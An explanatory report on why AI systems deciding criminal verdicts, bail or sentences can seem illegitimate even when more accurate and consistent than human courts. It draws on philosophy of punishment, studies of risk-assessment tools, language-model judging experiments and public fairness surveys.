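# Why algorithmic judgment in criminal cases can seem illegitimate even when it is more accurate and consistent

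## The intuition and the case that tests it

An algorithmic judgment is a verdict, sentence or bail decision that a computer system determines, even if a human signs it. Criminal courts have so far used computers mainly for research and paperwork, but AI systems can now read case files and write legal argument, which raises the question of whether they could also decide cases. Human courts convict some innocent people and acquit some guilty ones, and different judges often give similar offenders different sentences. An AI system might make fewer mistakes and sentence more consistently. Many people think it would be wrong to let one convict or sentence anybody even if it did. Lawyers and philosophers disagree about whether this reaction is justified. Some hold that a court owes a defendant something besides a correct decision, and that a computer cannot provide it, while others suspect that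 the reaction comes from prejudice against machines.

### What the intuition is

The intuition is that it would be wrong to let an AI court convict or sentence a person even if everyone knew it was at least as accurate and consistent as the human court it replaced. A court's verdicts are accurate when it convicts the guilty and acquits the innocent, and its sentences are accurate when they match whatever standard makes a sentence right. A court is consistent when it gives similar cases similar outcomes, even if those outcomes are all wrong.

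The "even if" clause sets aside most of the objections that people raise in public. AI systems make errors, including invented facts and citations, and they can absorb racial or class bias from their training records. An attacker could tamper with one, and a fault may go unnoticed if nobody can follow how the system reaches its outputs. These objections may well determine whether a ministry should buy such a system this year. But engineers might fix these faults, and human judges have prejudices and sometimes take bribes, so the objections don't favour either side until AI and human judges are compared. Someone who opposes AI judges only because they make things up should welcome one that does not, while someone with the intuition would still object to it.

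Appeals to empathy are harder to classify. Lord Sumption, a retired UK Supreme Court justice, thinks that AI lacks a judge's ability to empathise with people and their failings, according to *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges*, a Scottish Legal News report on his article in *The Daily Telegraph*. If empathy matters because it helps a judge find the right sentence, this is another objection about accuracy, and it wouldn't apply to a system that found the right sentence by other means. But Sumption also writes that a judge's work "can never be impersonal", which sounds like an objection that would hold however good the sentences were.

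Some legal scholars defend the intuition. In *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024) reports a strong intuition against replacing human judges with AI, even in an ideal future where nobody could tell their decisions apart, and lists Ian Kerr and Carissima Mathen, and Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson, as others who share it. On this view, the intuition will persist even though technical progress may remove objections based on error. Ebrahimi Afrouzi's explanation is that an AI decision lacks the right kind of basis, but there are several others.

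### Stages and degrees of delegation

A criminal case involves several different kinds of decision. At a bail hearing, the court decides whether a defendant awaits trial at home or in custody, largely by forecasting whether they will flee or commit another offence. The verdict concerns a past event. At sentencing, the court decides how much punishment the offence and the offender merit, which requires moral evaluation, although forecasts of reoffending often play a part too. Parole, the early release of a prisoner on conditions, again depends largely on forecasting. A person could object to an AI sentence but not to an AI bail decision. Anyone who defends the intuition therefore has to specify which stages their defence covers, and a defence based on moral evaluation applies less to bail than to punishment.

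Delegation also comes in degrees. A system gives advice when it summarises a file, finds precedents or supplies a risk score that the judge may use or ignore. It goes further when it recommends a particular outcome for a human to sign or reject. In full delegation, its output takes effect without a human decision. In a hybrid procedure, a human sees the recommendation and makes the final decision, and whether the result is an algorithmic judgment depends on how the human makes it. Ebrahimi Afrouzi notes that judges in many jurisdictions already issue payment orders by copying software output into a judgment. An overworked judge who reviews an AI's well-argued draft may be tempted just to affirm it. A judge who works through every case afresh avoids that temptation but makes the AI's decision redundant.

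This scale does not apply to measuring instruments. A breathalyser reading may settle a drink-driving case, but it supplies only a fact, and the law sets both the prohibition and the consequences.

In late 2026 courts use AI mostly for advice and drafting. The UK government plans to trial assistants in the Crown Court, which hears serious criminal cases in England and Wales. They will analyse case material, research the law and identify cases that are ready for trial, but the Ministry of Justice says they will play no part in judicial decisions, according to Scottish Legal News' *England: Judges to test AI assistants in bid to speed up Crown Court cases*. Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, issued in October, likewise provides for AI "to support but not replace judicial decision-making". Courts in Shenzhen, in southern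 China, have gone further and used a language model in more than 600,000 cases since June 2024, at first civil and commercial ones and now criminal ones as well. The judge reaches a preliminary decision, the model drafts the reasoning for it, and the judge revises the draft, according to 第一财经 (Yicai)'s *AI参与深圳超60万件案件审理，司法公正如何保障？* (2026). Abu Dhabi has come closer to delegating the decision with its "Judicial Assistant", which since 28 September has recommended decisions and drafted judgments for prosecutors and criminal courts in certain types of case. The recommendations do not bind them, according to Aletihad's *"قضاء أبوظبي" تبدأ التشغيل الفعلي للمرحلة الأولى من منصة الذكاء الاصطناعي القضائية* (2026). The emirate has also fully automated some orders, such as cancelling a travel ban or an arrest warrant once someone has paid a fine, according to The Law Reporters' *ADID Expands AI Integration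 to Automate Key Judicial procedures, Notary Services*. None of these courts lets a system convict or sentence on its own, and full delegation of criminal judgment is still mostly hypothetical.

### Legitimacy and perceived legitimacy

Legitimacy here means the right of a person or institution to make a binding decision. A decision-maker can have that right and still be mistaken. When a properly constituted court convicts an innocent woman on evidence that misled everyone, the conviction is wrong, but it binds the police and the prison until an appeal court quashes it. Someone can also be correct without having the right to decide. Suppose a man correctly works out which of his neighbours burgled his house and locks the burglar in a cellar for exactly the term a judge would have imposed. He has no right to do this, even though he has identified the right culprit and chosen the right punishment.

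So whether a court decides more accurately is a different question from whether it has the right to decide, and someone can consistently accept that an AI court is more accurate while doubting that it has that right. The two are probably connected. A court that got nearly every case wrong would surely lose its right to decide, and greater accuracy may be part of what gives a court that right. The examples also don't rule out a legitimate AI court, since a legislature might appoint one by statute, though whether a statute would be enough is part of the dispute.

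Perceived legitimacy is how far people believe that a decision-maker has the right to decide, and surveys and experiments can measure it. Sumption's article makes claims about both legitimacy and perceived legitimacy. Scottish Legal News quotes him as saying that judging is "an inherently human business", which is a claim about legitimacy. He also predicts that people will accept adverse decisions less readily when they seem to come from a machine. That prediction could prove false within a generation as people grow used to AI, but this would not by itself change whether judging ought to be left to humans. People can also have confidence in courts that do not deserve it, as many white citizens in the segregated American South did in all-white juries.

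Perceived legitimacy still matters in practice. Courts depend on people obeying rulings that go against them, and a government could reasonably hold off on introducing an AI court for fear of losing that cooperation. But this gives the intuition no independent support, because the reason for objecting is then only that other people object, and they may or may not have a good reason.

### The stipulated case

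To isolate the intuition, suppose that 1,000 defendants come to trial, 600 of them guilty and 400 innocent. A human court would convict 4% of the innocent and acquit 8% of the guilty, while an AI court would convict 1% of the innocent and acquit 5% of the guilty.

| | Human court | AI court |
|---|---|---|
| Innocent defendants convicted | 16 | 4 |
| Guilty defendants acquitted | 48 | 30 |
| All wrong verdicts | 64 | 34 |
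| All convictions | 568 | 574 |
| Innocent people as a share of those convicted | 2.8% | 0.7% |

The figures are illustrative. Real error rates are hard to establish, since a court's verdict is often the best evidence anyone has of who was guilty. It matters that the AI court does better on both kinds of error, because if it spared innocent people only by letting more guilty ones go, critics could object to that trade-off. Instead, it convicts six more people in total but twelve fewer innocent people.

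Suppose also that the AI court treats like cases alike at least as reliably as the human court, in both verdicts and sentences, and that everyone knows all this and knows when a court is using AI. Public knowledge matters because a defendant who cannot find out how good a system is, or whether a court is using it, has a grievance for that reason alone. Mihalovich and Johnson (2026) report in *Jueces de California están probando un nuevo asistente judicial con inteligencia artificial* that California judges are now testing an AI assistant without the parties knowing whether it is reviewing their case.

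This supposition goes beyond Ebrahimi Afrouzi's, in which nobody can tell an AI judge's decisions from a human judge's. That AI judge would save time and money, but it would convict the same innocent people. Here, keeping the human court means twelve more wrongful convictions in every thousand trials, and anyone who wants to keep it has to defend accepting those convictions.

The four innocent people whom the AI court convicts have a grave complaint, but so does anyone wrongly convicted, including the sixteen innocent people whom the human court convicts. One of the four might add that the human court would have acquitted her, and she may be right, because the totals don't show whether the two courts wrongly convict the same people. Before the trial, though, an innocent defendant who knew only the error rates had every reason to prefer the AI court, where her risk of conviction was one in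 100 rather than one in 25. A guilty defendant would prefer the human court, where the chance of escaping conviction is 8% rather than 5%, but it is hard to see that as a grievance against the AI court.

A more revealing case is a defendant who did commit the robbery he is charged with. The AI court convicts him and gives him the same sentence that the human court would have given, and that other robbers like him receive. On the figures above, both courts would convict at least 522 of the 600 guilty defendants. He cannot complain of error, unequal treatment or bad odds. Any complaint he has left must be about how the court reached its decision, or who or what made it. He might say that nobody considered his case and decided it for reasons, that a machine is in no position to condemn him, or that no one who made the decision can be called to answer for it.

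Such a complaint could be sound but only pro tanto, the philosophers' term for a reason that other reasons can outweigh. Someone who holds the objection in this form may think that the AI court wrongs the robber in some way, and still vote for it because of the twelve innocent people. If the objection is absolute, no gain in accuracy can outweigh it. China's Supreme People's Court has adopted an absolute rule. Its 2022 opinion on AI in the courts, as cited by 第一财经, bars AI from replacing judges however advanced the technology becomes. But lawmakers often adopt absolute rules for practical reasons, so this one is weak evidence that its drafters hold an absolute moral view. Ebrahimi Afrouzi's position is also hard to classify. Ebrahimi Afrouzi writes that the lack of a proper rationale "forbids the use of AI judges", but a few pages later says the hard question is how much people are willing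 to give up for such rationales, which implies that rationales can be traded for other things.

The pro tanto version is much easier to defend, because it requires only identifying something the robber loses, without settling how much that loss matters. Arguing that sparing twelve innocent people matters more gives a reason to set up the AI court, but does not show that the intuition is baseless.

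### Two ways to rationalise a judgment

To rationalise a judgment can mean finding the reason that justifies it, perhaps one that the person who made it had sensed but could not put into words, or inventing a respectable reason for a judgment that came from somewhere else. In Shenzhen, the model writes its reasoning after the judge has reached a preliminary decision, so the draft might set out what justifies the decision or make a mistake look justified. Liu Zhuang, a law professor at the University of Hong Kong who has studied the system since its early days, worries that fluent reasoning in support of a judge's first view could entrench the judge's errors, though he told 第一财经 that there is not yet enough evidence for this.

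Both senses apply to the intuition too. Someone who recoils from AI judges might give bias as the reason. When shown an unbiased system, she objects that it could be hacked, and when it proves secure, she objects that it lacks empathy. She may seem to be searching for a cover story, but someone with a good reason who was slow to find the words for it would probably act the same way. An observer cannot tell which is true from her behaviour alone.

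Scholars disagree about whether this unease is justified. Ebrahimi Afrouzi tries to justify it, but he also warns that critics sometimes hold AI to standards that human judges do not meet, and he wants to separate good reasons for the unease from "mere bias". The American law professor Eugene Volokh thinks a preference for human judges needs a reason. In a passage that Ebrahimi Afrouzi quotes, he argues that once AI judges can write persuasive legal arguments, there will be "little reason to prefer human judges" for most legal questions.

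Liu, who favours the spread of court AI, thinks some of the public's distrust rests on a misunderstanding, because people picture a machine that takes in a case and puts out a verdict, which is not what Shenzhen has built. He may be right about Shenzhen, but the stipulated case involves exactly such a machine, so clearing up the misunderstanding would leave the intuition unchanged. Even if a model could one day weigh complex evidence and reach a judgment alone, Liu expects it to remain an assistant, because he thinks a human being must always bear final responsibility for a judgment.

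## What accuracy and consistency mean in verdicts and sentences

The stipulated case supposes that an AI court is at least as accurate as a human one, which makes sense only if there is a correct answer for its decisions to match. Verdicts usually have one, since a defendant accused of robbing a shop either did it or did not, whatever a court later decides. If a judge then sends him to prison for four years, it is less clear what would make four years the correct term, or whether a correct term exists.

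### What a correct decision would match

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the American philosopher John Rawls distinguished imperfect from pure procedural justice. Imperfect procedural justice applies where there is a standard for the right outcome that is independent of the procedure, but no procedure that always meets it. Rawls's example was the criminal trial, which should convict the defendant if and only if he committed the offence, but sometimes reaches the wrong verdict even when everyone follows the rules. Pure procedural justice applies where there is no independent standard, and an outcome is fair because people followed a fair procedure to reach it. Rawls's example was gambling, where any distribution of money is fair if it results from fair bets, freely placed, with no cheating. The bets must actually take place, so a thief who moves money around to match a possible result of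 fair betting has not made the distribution fair.

If Rawls is right about trials, one court's verdicts can be more accurate than another's. His account doesn't fit trials perfectly, because the law defines some offences and defences in evaluative terms. Jurors may have to decide whether a man who hit an intruder used reasonable force, and two juries could disagree about that even if they agreed about every blow.

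Sentencing involves fact-finding too. Slobogin points out in *Applying the Rules of Evidence to Expert Testimony About Risk* that judgments of culpability at sentencing often depend on fine gradations in the offender's state of mind. A court can be wrong about whether an attack was planned, for example. But two judges who agree on all the facts still have to decide how long a sentence those facts warrant.

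Perhaps there is a right sentence length, which the offender deserves or which would do the most good, and judges try to find it. Sentencing would then be another case of imperfect procedural justice. Or perhaps morality and law fix only outer limits, say three to five years for this robbery, and the judge's decision settles the rest. A four-year sentence would then be right because a properly appointed judge heard both sides and chose it, and three and a half years would have been just as right if the judge had chosen it. An AI court could still be more accurate than a human court by staying within the limits more often, but neither could be more accurate than the other inside them. According to research cited in *Punishment after Life*, judges' sentences cluster on whole and even numbers without any formal legal reason. This fits both views, since judges could be rounding off an estimate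 or could have nothing precise to estimate.

Pure procedural justice supports an objection to AI courts only if a fair procedure has to include a human judge. On that assumption, an opponent might argue that the procedure makes a sentence right, so an AI's four-year sentence may be wrong even though a judge would also have chosen four years, just as the thief's distribution is unfair. But whether a fair procedure has to include a human judge is the point in dispute, and Rawls's distinction gives no reason to think it does.

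### Ryberg, Douglas and the missing standard

The philosopher Ryberg (2024), in *Criminal Justice and Artificial Intelligence*, asks what would make one sentencing algorithm better than another, supposing that engineers have dealt with bias, opacity and cost. He finds no test that is both plausible and usable. In *Punishment and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he extends the argument to a "robojudge" that would replace human judges.

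The simplest test of an algorithm is whether its sentences match those that human judges would give. Ryberg calls this the indistinguishability criterion, and he rejects it because human sentences can be wrong. Suppose a biased judge would give an offender eight months and would have given six without the bias. An algorithm that gives six months fails the test even though its sentence is better. The test cannot show that an algorithm sentences better than judges do, just as a hospital that scored software by its agreement with radiologists could never discover that the software read scans better than they did.

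Ryberg's "penal ethical criterion" compares sentences with those that the best ethical theory of punishment requires. He regards this as close to a truism, but nobody can apply it yet, partly because philosophers disagree about which theory is best. Retributivists hold that punishment should give offenders what they deserve, while consequentialists justify it by its good effects, such as preventing crime. Even if philosophers agreed on one of these theories, they could not derive exact sentences from it. A consequentialist would need to know whether a seventh month in prison for a particular burglar does more good than harm, and the evidence is not precise enough to show this. Retributivists mostly defend ordinal proportionality, the principle that graver crimes deserve heavier punishments and equally grave crimes equal ones. A scale that gives one month for theft, six for robbery and sixty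 for murder satisfies this principle, and so does the same scale with every figure multiplied by four.

Many penal theorists of both schools agree that courts in the United States and elsewhere punish too severely. Ryberg therefore considers preferring whichever algorithm is more lenient, which he calls the over-punishment criterion. This works when one algorithm is more lenient in every case. But realistic competing algorithms would stay close to current practice, and each would probably be more lenient in some cases. In Ryberg's example, one algorithm gives three offenders 3, 6 and 8 months, another gives them 4, 3 and 9, and all six sentences are too long. The first algorithm is more lenient toward two of the three offenders, but its sentences total 17 months and the other's total 16. Ryberg knows of no retributivist who has worked out how to compare such patterns.

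Thomas Douglas, a philosopher at Oxford, replied that a rough standard would be enough. According to Ryberg's answer, *Artificial Intelligence and the Assessment of Sentencing Algorithms* (2024), Douglas would ask experts with different views of punishment for the best sentence in each case, take the mean or median as a target, and prefer the algorithm whose sentences come closer to the targets overall. If the targets for the three offenders were 2, 4 and 5 months, the first algorithm would miss by 1, 2 and 3 months, or six in all, and the second by 2, 1 and 4, or seven in all, so he would prefer the first. Douglas claims only that this method is "very likely" to pick out the better algorithm, not that the targets are the right sentences.

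Ryberg likes the idea but doubts that it solves the problem. Experts disagree about types of punishment as well as amounts, and nobody can average a prison term with an alternative to prison. Even where they disagree only about length, the average may have no basis. If a consequentialist's theory implies one year and a retributivist's implies three, both will think a two-year sentence wrong. Ryberg thinks the most important problem is that the experts' theories often don't imply a specific figure at all.

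The objection to compromises is weaker than it looks. Suppose one year and three years are equally likely to be the right sentence. A two-year sentence is certain to be wrong by one year. A one-year sentence is equally likely to be exactly right or wrong by two years, so its average error is also one year. If a two-year mistake is more than twice as bad as a one-year mistake, the compromise is the better choice. The lack of figures is a more serious problem. Experts would no doubt name some if pressed, but their intuitions probably depend a good deal on the sentences courts already give, so Douglas's targets would make current practice the standard again.

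### Hasday's ways of showing greater accuracy

Hasday (2025), in *Accuracy and the Robot Judge*, compares AI judges with a radar system that can judge whether a baseball pitch passed through the strike zone. Human umpires get about 8% of these calls wrong, and even critics who want to keep them concede that the system is more accurate. There is no such agreement about any AI judge in law. To show that one is better than human judges, Hasday says, its supporters need a consensus on what a type of decision is for, a measure of success, and evidence that the AI scores higher. In his view, the later stages of a criminal case don't meet the first requirement, because sentencing has several aims at once: retribution, deterrence, incapacitation and rehabilitation.

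Hasday proposes measuring how often higher courts agree with a judge. His example is the US Board of Immigration Appeals. A federal appeals court once complained that it had reversed the board's decisions, wholly or partly, in 40% of cases over a year. Hasday would assign cases at random to human and AI members of the board and compare how often the human judges who review the board's decisions agreed with each group.

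This applies the indistinguishability criterion to higher judges, so if they share a prejudice, an AI judge scores well by sharing it too. The measure makes most sense for questions of law, where the legal system gives higher courts the last word. It suits trial verdicts badly because appeal judges do not see the witnesses. Also, in the United States the prosecution generally cannot appeal against an acquittal, so wrongful acquittals would hardly ever count. In a footnote, Hasday suggests a better test for verdicts, one that does not depend on any court's judgment. AI judges would be given the transcripts of trials in which later evidence, such as a DNA test, confirmed or contradicted the court's findings. However, useful DNA evidence is found mainly in murders and sexual assaults, so an AI judge that scores well on those cases might not do as well on fraud.

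Hasday also describes an AI judge that would predict how each human judge qualified to hear a case would decide it, and adopt the majority's answer. He relies on the Condorcet Jury Theorem, an eighteenth-century result about voting. If each judge independently has a 70% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, a majority of three is right 78% of the time and a majority of eleven 92% of the time. The theorem assumes that the judges do not all make the same mistakes. If one lying witness would fool all eleven, the majority is no more accurate than a single judge. Even with good predictions, somebody has to decide how to count them. In Hasday's example, two judges each have a two-thirds chance of granting a motion and a third is certain to deny it. If the AI counts each judge's likelier vote, it grants the motion by two to one, but a judge picked at random would deny it five times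 in nine.

### Consistency without accuracy

Suppose a robbery merits four years in prison. One judge gives such robbers two years and another gives them six, and each hears half the cases. An algorithm gives every robber six years.

| | Average sentence | Gap between like offenders | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two judges | 4 years | 4 years | 2 years |
| Algorithm that always gives 6 | 6 years | none | 2 years |
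| Algorithm that always gives 5 | 5 years | none | 1 year |

The first algorithm is perfectly consistent but never gives the correct sentence. Its average error equals the judges', but its sentences are always too long. Among 100 robbers, the judges give half a total of 100 years too many and the other half a total of 100 years too few, while the algorithm gives the whole group a total of 200 years too many. Anyone who thinks excessive punishment is worse than excessive leniency should prefer the judges. An algorithm that always gave five years would be more consistent and more accurate than the judges, but it would still over-punish everyone.

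Researchers can measure inconsistency by giving many judges the same case file, or by comparing the decisions of judges who are assigned cases at random. Neither method requires knowing the correct sentence, so evidence about consistency is much easier to collect than evidence about accuracy. But researchers must decide which cases are alike, and that depends on a view about what should affect a sentence. If being the only parent of a small child is a reason for a shorter sentence, a court that ignores it is treating different cases as if they were the same.

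The United States has tried on a large scale to make human judges more consistent. Federal judges used to choose sentences within very wide limits. Under a 1984 statute, a commission wrote guidelines that took effect in 1987, with a grid of 43 offence levels and six categories of criminal history. Each cell gave a narrow range in months, which bound judges in most cases until the Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory in 2005. Hasday considers whether the guidelines were an early version of his majority-following judge, since the ranges were purportedly based mainly on average past practice.

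Judges' sentences became somewhat more alike under the federal sentencing guidelines. James Anderson, Jeffrey Kling and Kate Stith compared judges with similar caseloads and found that the expected gap between two typical judges' average sentences fell from 17%, or 4.9 months, in 1986–87 to 11%, or 3.9 months, in 1988–93. Sentences also became much harsher. The Sentencing Commission's own fifteen-year review found that the time a federal offender could expect to serve roughly doubled between 1984 and 2002, partly because of the guidelines and partly because Congress had passed mandatory minimum sentences and abolished parole. For drug offences, the guidelines adopted a ratio from Congress that treated one gram of crack cocaine like 100 grams of powder. A judge who applied this ratio was consistent by the guidelines' standard, but Congress later decided that the ratio was wrong and cut it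 to 18 to one.

The guidelines left judges less room to respond to the individual defendant, since family ties and employment were not ordinarily relevant. Prosecutors gained influence because the sentence now depended more on the charge. Daly, in *Artificial Administration in Action*, describes sentencing as an individualised analysis of the offender, the offence and the public interest, which such rules restrict. Hessick (2026) argues more generally that pursuing equal treatment often means sacrificing justice, especially when rules about punishment are fixed in advance. A judge interviewed in *The challenges of being imperfect* describes a prosecutor who works from fixed tables whatever the circumstances. The judge instead looks up earlier sentences and then goes by "some sort of intuition", and sees this as a middle way between completely rigid criteria and none.

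The guidelines are only partial evidence about AI, because a sentencing grid has to ignore most facts so that a person can look up the answer. An AI court could consider thousands of facts and still treat identical cases identically. But it would also apply a mistaken standard to every offender in the country, with no lenient judges to offset it.

### How far the premise holds today

The best evidence about the accuracy of human verdicts comes from American death sentences, because lawyers keep investigating those cases for years. In 2014, Samuel Gross and colleagues used the rate at which courts exonerated prisoners on death row to estimate that at least 4.1% of people sentenced to death were innocent. The rate of wrongful convictions for ordinary crimes could be higher or lower. Researchers have much better evidence about the accuracy of forecasts, because they can see whether a released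 defendant misses court or is arrested again.

*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews research, most of it American, on tools that forecast whether a person will offend. Studies usually measure their accuracy by the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a tool gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen person who goes on to offend than to one who does not. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A tool with an AUC of 0.7 ranks three in ten of these pairs the wrong way round. Six pretrial tools had AUCs between 0.64 and 0.73, and sentencing tools had AUCs between 0.57 and 0.75 in studies of more than 500 people. Most of the tools are simple point systems based on items such as age and criminal record, so these results tell us little about what newer AI could do.

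An algorithm need not be very accurate or consistent to outperform human judges. In experiments, judges show hindsight bias and anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls a later estimate towards it. Asylum judges differ greatly in their decisions even when they receive cases at random. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a bail experiment in which a rule using only two factors best explained the decisions of 75.5% of participants, although judges say they weigh many.

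Comparing judges with algorithms is difficult because nobody can observe what detained people would have done if released. Assuming they would have behaved like released people with the same record can make release look safer than it is, because a judge may have jailed them for something the record omits, such as a gang tattoo. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues reduced this problem in a 2018 study of bail in New York City. Cases there go to strict and lenient judges more or less at random, so the researchers could use the behavior of people released by lenient judges to estimate how some of the people jailed by strict judges would have behaved. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, they tried a range of assumptions.

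The study found that judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk nearly as often as those with a 48% risk. Stricter judges jailed additional people from across the whole range of risk, rather than only the next riskiest. In simulations, an algorithm that jailed as many people as the judges did cut crime, measured mainly by missed court dates, by 14.4% to 24.7%. It could instead jail 18.5% to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime.

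Later studies complicate this result. Using the same data, Ashesh Rambachan estimated that at least 20% of the judges made systematic errors in prediction. Letting an algorithm decide the cases where those errors occurred was a clear improvement, but whether to let it decide every case depended on how bad one thinks it is to jail someone needlessly. Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues found that a widely used point system, the Public Safety Assessment, made more errors than judges and was needlessly harsh. In a randomised trial with 1,891 cases, judges who saw its recommendations followed them 70% of the time, but their error rates did not differ significantly from those of judges who did not see them. A study of 62 judges found that some outperformed an algorithm, apparently by making better use of details that it lacked. So it is already realistic for an algorithm to forecast better than most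 judges, but the advantage depends on the algorithm and the judge.

### A better forecast and a better sentence

A more accurate forecast of reoffending may not produce a more accurate sentence. In 2013 a Wisconsin court convicted Paul Zilly of stealing a lawnmower and tools. The lawyers had agreed on a year in county jail, but after seeing a high risk score from COMPAS, a commercial risk tool, the judge gave him two years in state prison. Castro, Rubel and Schwartz (2024), in *Does predictive sentencing make sense?*, argue that no plausible theory of punishment supports lengthening a sentence just because the offender is likely to reoffend. They would still allow forecasts to guide other decisions, such as who receives supervision or therapy.

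Consequentialism seems to be the theory most favourable to longer sentences for people judged dangerous, since prison keeps them off the streets. Castro and colleagues reply that longer sentences deter few people and that time in prison can make offenders worse. They cite a review by David Roodman, whose best estimate is that additional imprisonment has zero effect on crime in the United States today. They also cite a study of California's law imposing long terms for a third serious offence, which found that the law deterred about 31,000 crimes a year at a cost of $4.6 billion, or nearly $150,000 per crime. They add that punishment responds to a crime already committed, so extra time for a future crime may be crime control but is not punishment for the original offence.

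The empirical part of this argument is incomplete, because an average effect of zero could combine a large benefit from holding the few most dangerous offenders with harm from holding everyone else. A much better forecast would help to tell the two groups apart. The conceptual part does not depend on the quality of the forecast. If Zilly's sentence should depend only on what he did, even a perfect prediction of his future would be irrelevant to it.

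### Language models as judges

Language models can read a whole case file, so tests of them come closer to the stipulated case. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o an experiment that other researchers had run on 31 US federal judges. The task was to decide a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case. Its four versions varied whether the defendant was presented sympathetically and whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions but sympathy did not, as with law students who had taken part in the same experiment. The judges showed the opposite pattern, and rewording the instructions did not make the model decide more like them.

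The model did better than the judges if accuracy means following the law, but the judges may have done better if a good judge sometimes tempers the law in response to the person on trial. A Washington Post column quoted in University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post* says the result shows either the judges' "manifest fallibility" or "their superior wisdom". The experiment can't show which is right, because it measured what influenced each decision and had no independent record of the correct one.

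Accuracy is also hard to judge in risk assessment. In the pilot study *Human Experts and AI Models in Offender Risk Assessment*, language models and human professionals used a standard guide to assess offenders. The models put 47% of their assessments in the "medium-high" to "high" range, compared with 30% for the humans. The models may have been too cautious or may have applied the guide more strictly, and only data on the offenders' later conduct could settle which.

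Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026), in *Generative Misinterpretation*, argue that language models are not yet fit for use in judges' chambers, even for interpreting a term in a contract or statute. Such assessments go out of date quickly, as far more capable models have already replaced GPT-4o, which came out in 2024. A stronger model may well apply precedent better, but that will not settle how much weight precedent should have against sympathy.

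### Where the stipulation holds

The assumption that an algorithm is more accurate than a judge or jury makes sense for verdicts on disputed facts, and researchers could test part of it on old cases where new evidence has emerged. It also makes sense for bail, once a legislature has decided what bail is for and how many needless detentions it will accept to prevent one offence. The assumption that an algorithm is more consistent makes sense at every stage, given an agreed list of the features that make cases alike.

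"More accurate" has no settled meaning for the length of a sentence, beyond avoiding sentences that every serious theory of punishment rejects. But we can weaken the stipulation and suppose that the AI court gives each offender the sentence a human court would have given. Its sentences are then as accurate as the human court's, whichever theory of punishment is true and even if none is. The convicted robber therefore still cannot complain that a human court would have judged his punishment better. However, supporters of the AI court cannot cite the twelve innocent people it spares as a reason to let it choose his sentence as well, because sparing them is a benefit of its verdicts.

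## How people judge human and AI courts in experiments

Researchers have asked people to rate how fair a decision seems when a human makes it and when an AI system makes it under otherwise similar conditions. The difference between the two ratings is called the human-AI fairness gap. It measures perceived legitimacy only roughly, because someone can think a procedure is a little unfair and still accept the court's right to decide. But it gives some idea of how widespread unease about AI judges is and what increases or reduces it. Researchers don't seem to have asked the public about the case this report stipulates, in which the algorithm is more accurate and consistent.

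*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025), a review of 251 studies, cites a 2018 Pew Research Center poll that asked Americans about a computer program that scores prisoners who are up for parole. In the poll, 56% called the program unacceptable and 42% called it acceptable. Some of the 56% may have been thinking of errors or racial bias, which the stipulated case excludes. Experiments can isolate the intuition better than opinion polls because the researcher controls what each participant reads about the system.

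### Three decisions against John Smith

*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) reports two large experiments in the United States. For the first, in September 2020, a survey company recruited 1,710 adults who matched the population in age, gender, race and politics. Each read one short story about a 25-year-old called John Smith. In one version, John wants a refund for a $2,500 camera that he says arrived with a smudge on the lens. In another, he asks for bail after the police find four pounds of marijuana in his car. In the third, he waved a gun at a bank teller during a robbery, and the teller died of a heart attack. He has pleaded guilty to manslaughter, which carries five to fifteen years. John loses in every version, so he gets no refund, stays in jail until his trial, or receives the maximum sentence.

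The researchers varied three other things at random. First, the decision-maker was either a human or an algorithm. They described both as highly competent, and in the bail story either one could predict flight and further offences "to a very high degree of accuracy". Second, John either had a hearing or did not. If he had a hearing before an algorithm, he spoke to a computer that transcribed his words, and the algorithm could assess his credibility and emotions. Third, the decision-maker's reasoning either worked like a flowchart, which anyone could follow and rerun with different facts, or was too complex to describe in simple terms.

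Participants then said how far they agreed that the procedure was fair, on a scale from 1 to 7. Those who read about an algorithm gave ratings 0.47 points lower on average. A hearing raised ratings by about 0.3 points, and so did reasoning that people could follow. The average ratings for each story, which follow from the published regression, were:

| | Human | Algorithm | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
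| Camera refund | 3.6 | 3.2 | 0.4 |
| Bail | 4.6 | 4.2 | 0.4 |
| Manslaughter sentence | 5.0 | 4.4 | 0.6 |

If people object to AI judges mainly because punishment requires moral evaluation, the gap should be widest for the sentence. It was, but the differences between the stories were well within what chance could produce. The data are compatible with a sentencing gap anywhere from 0.25 points narrower to about 0.65 points wider than the refund gap. So the experiment found no evidence that people mind an AI sentence more than an AI refund decision, but it could easily have missed a real difference.

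The ratings are also higher than the intuition might suggest. The midpoint of the scale is 4, so participants leaned slightly towards agreeing that the algorithm's sentencing procedure was fair, and they rated it above a human arbitrator's handling of the camera dispute. But an average can hide strong objections. A gap of 0.47 would appear if everyone took about half a point off for the algorithm, but also if one person in five took off more than two points and the rest took off nothing. Only in the second case could we say that a minority holds the intuition firmly.

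### A hearing before a machine

In March 2021 the same researchers repeated the bail story with 5,086 people to test whether a hearing or clear reasoning raises ratings less for an algorithm than for a human judge. A hearing might help an algorithm less because talking to a machine can seem pointless. In the first experiment, a hearing had raised ratings by 0.47 points for a human and 0.13 for an algorithm, but the difference just missed statistical significance.

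In the larger experiment the figures were 0.36 and 0.23, and the difference was again not significant. Chen and colleagues conclude that people do not regard a hearing before an AI judge as meaningless, which seems right, since having a hearing raised ratings in both experiments. They also conclude that a hearing helps both kinds of judge equally, but this is less certain. The difference was in the same direction in both experiments, and roughly pooling the results gives a difference of about 0.17 points, which is borderline significant.

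The overall gap in the second experiment was not large, at 0.58 points, or about a third of a standard deviation. If we picked one participant at random from each group, the one who had read about a human judge would give the higher rating roughly 59% of the time, counting ties as half. A hearing and clear reasoning together added about the same number of points, so participants rated an algorithm that offered both about as fair as a human judge who offered neither. The researchers call this "algorithmic offsetting".

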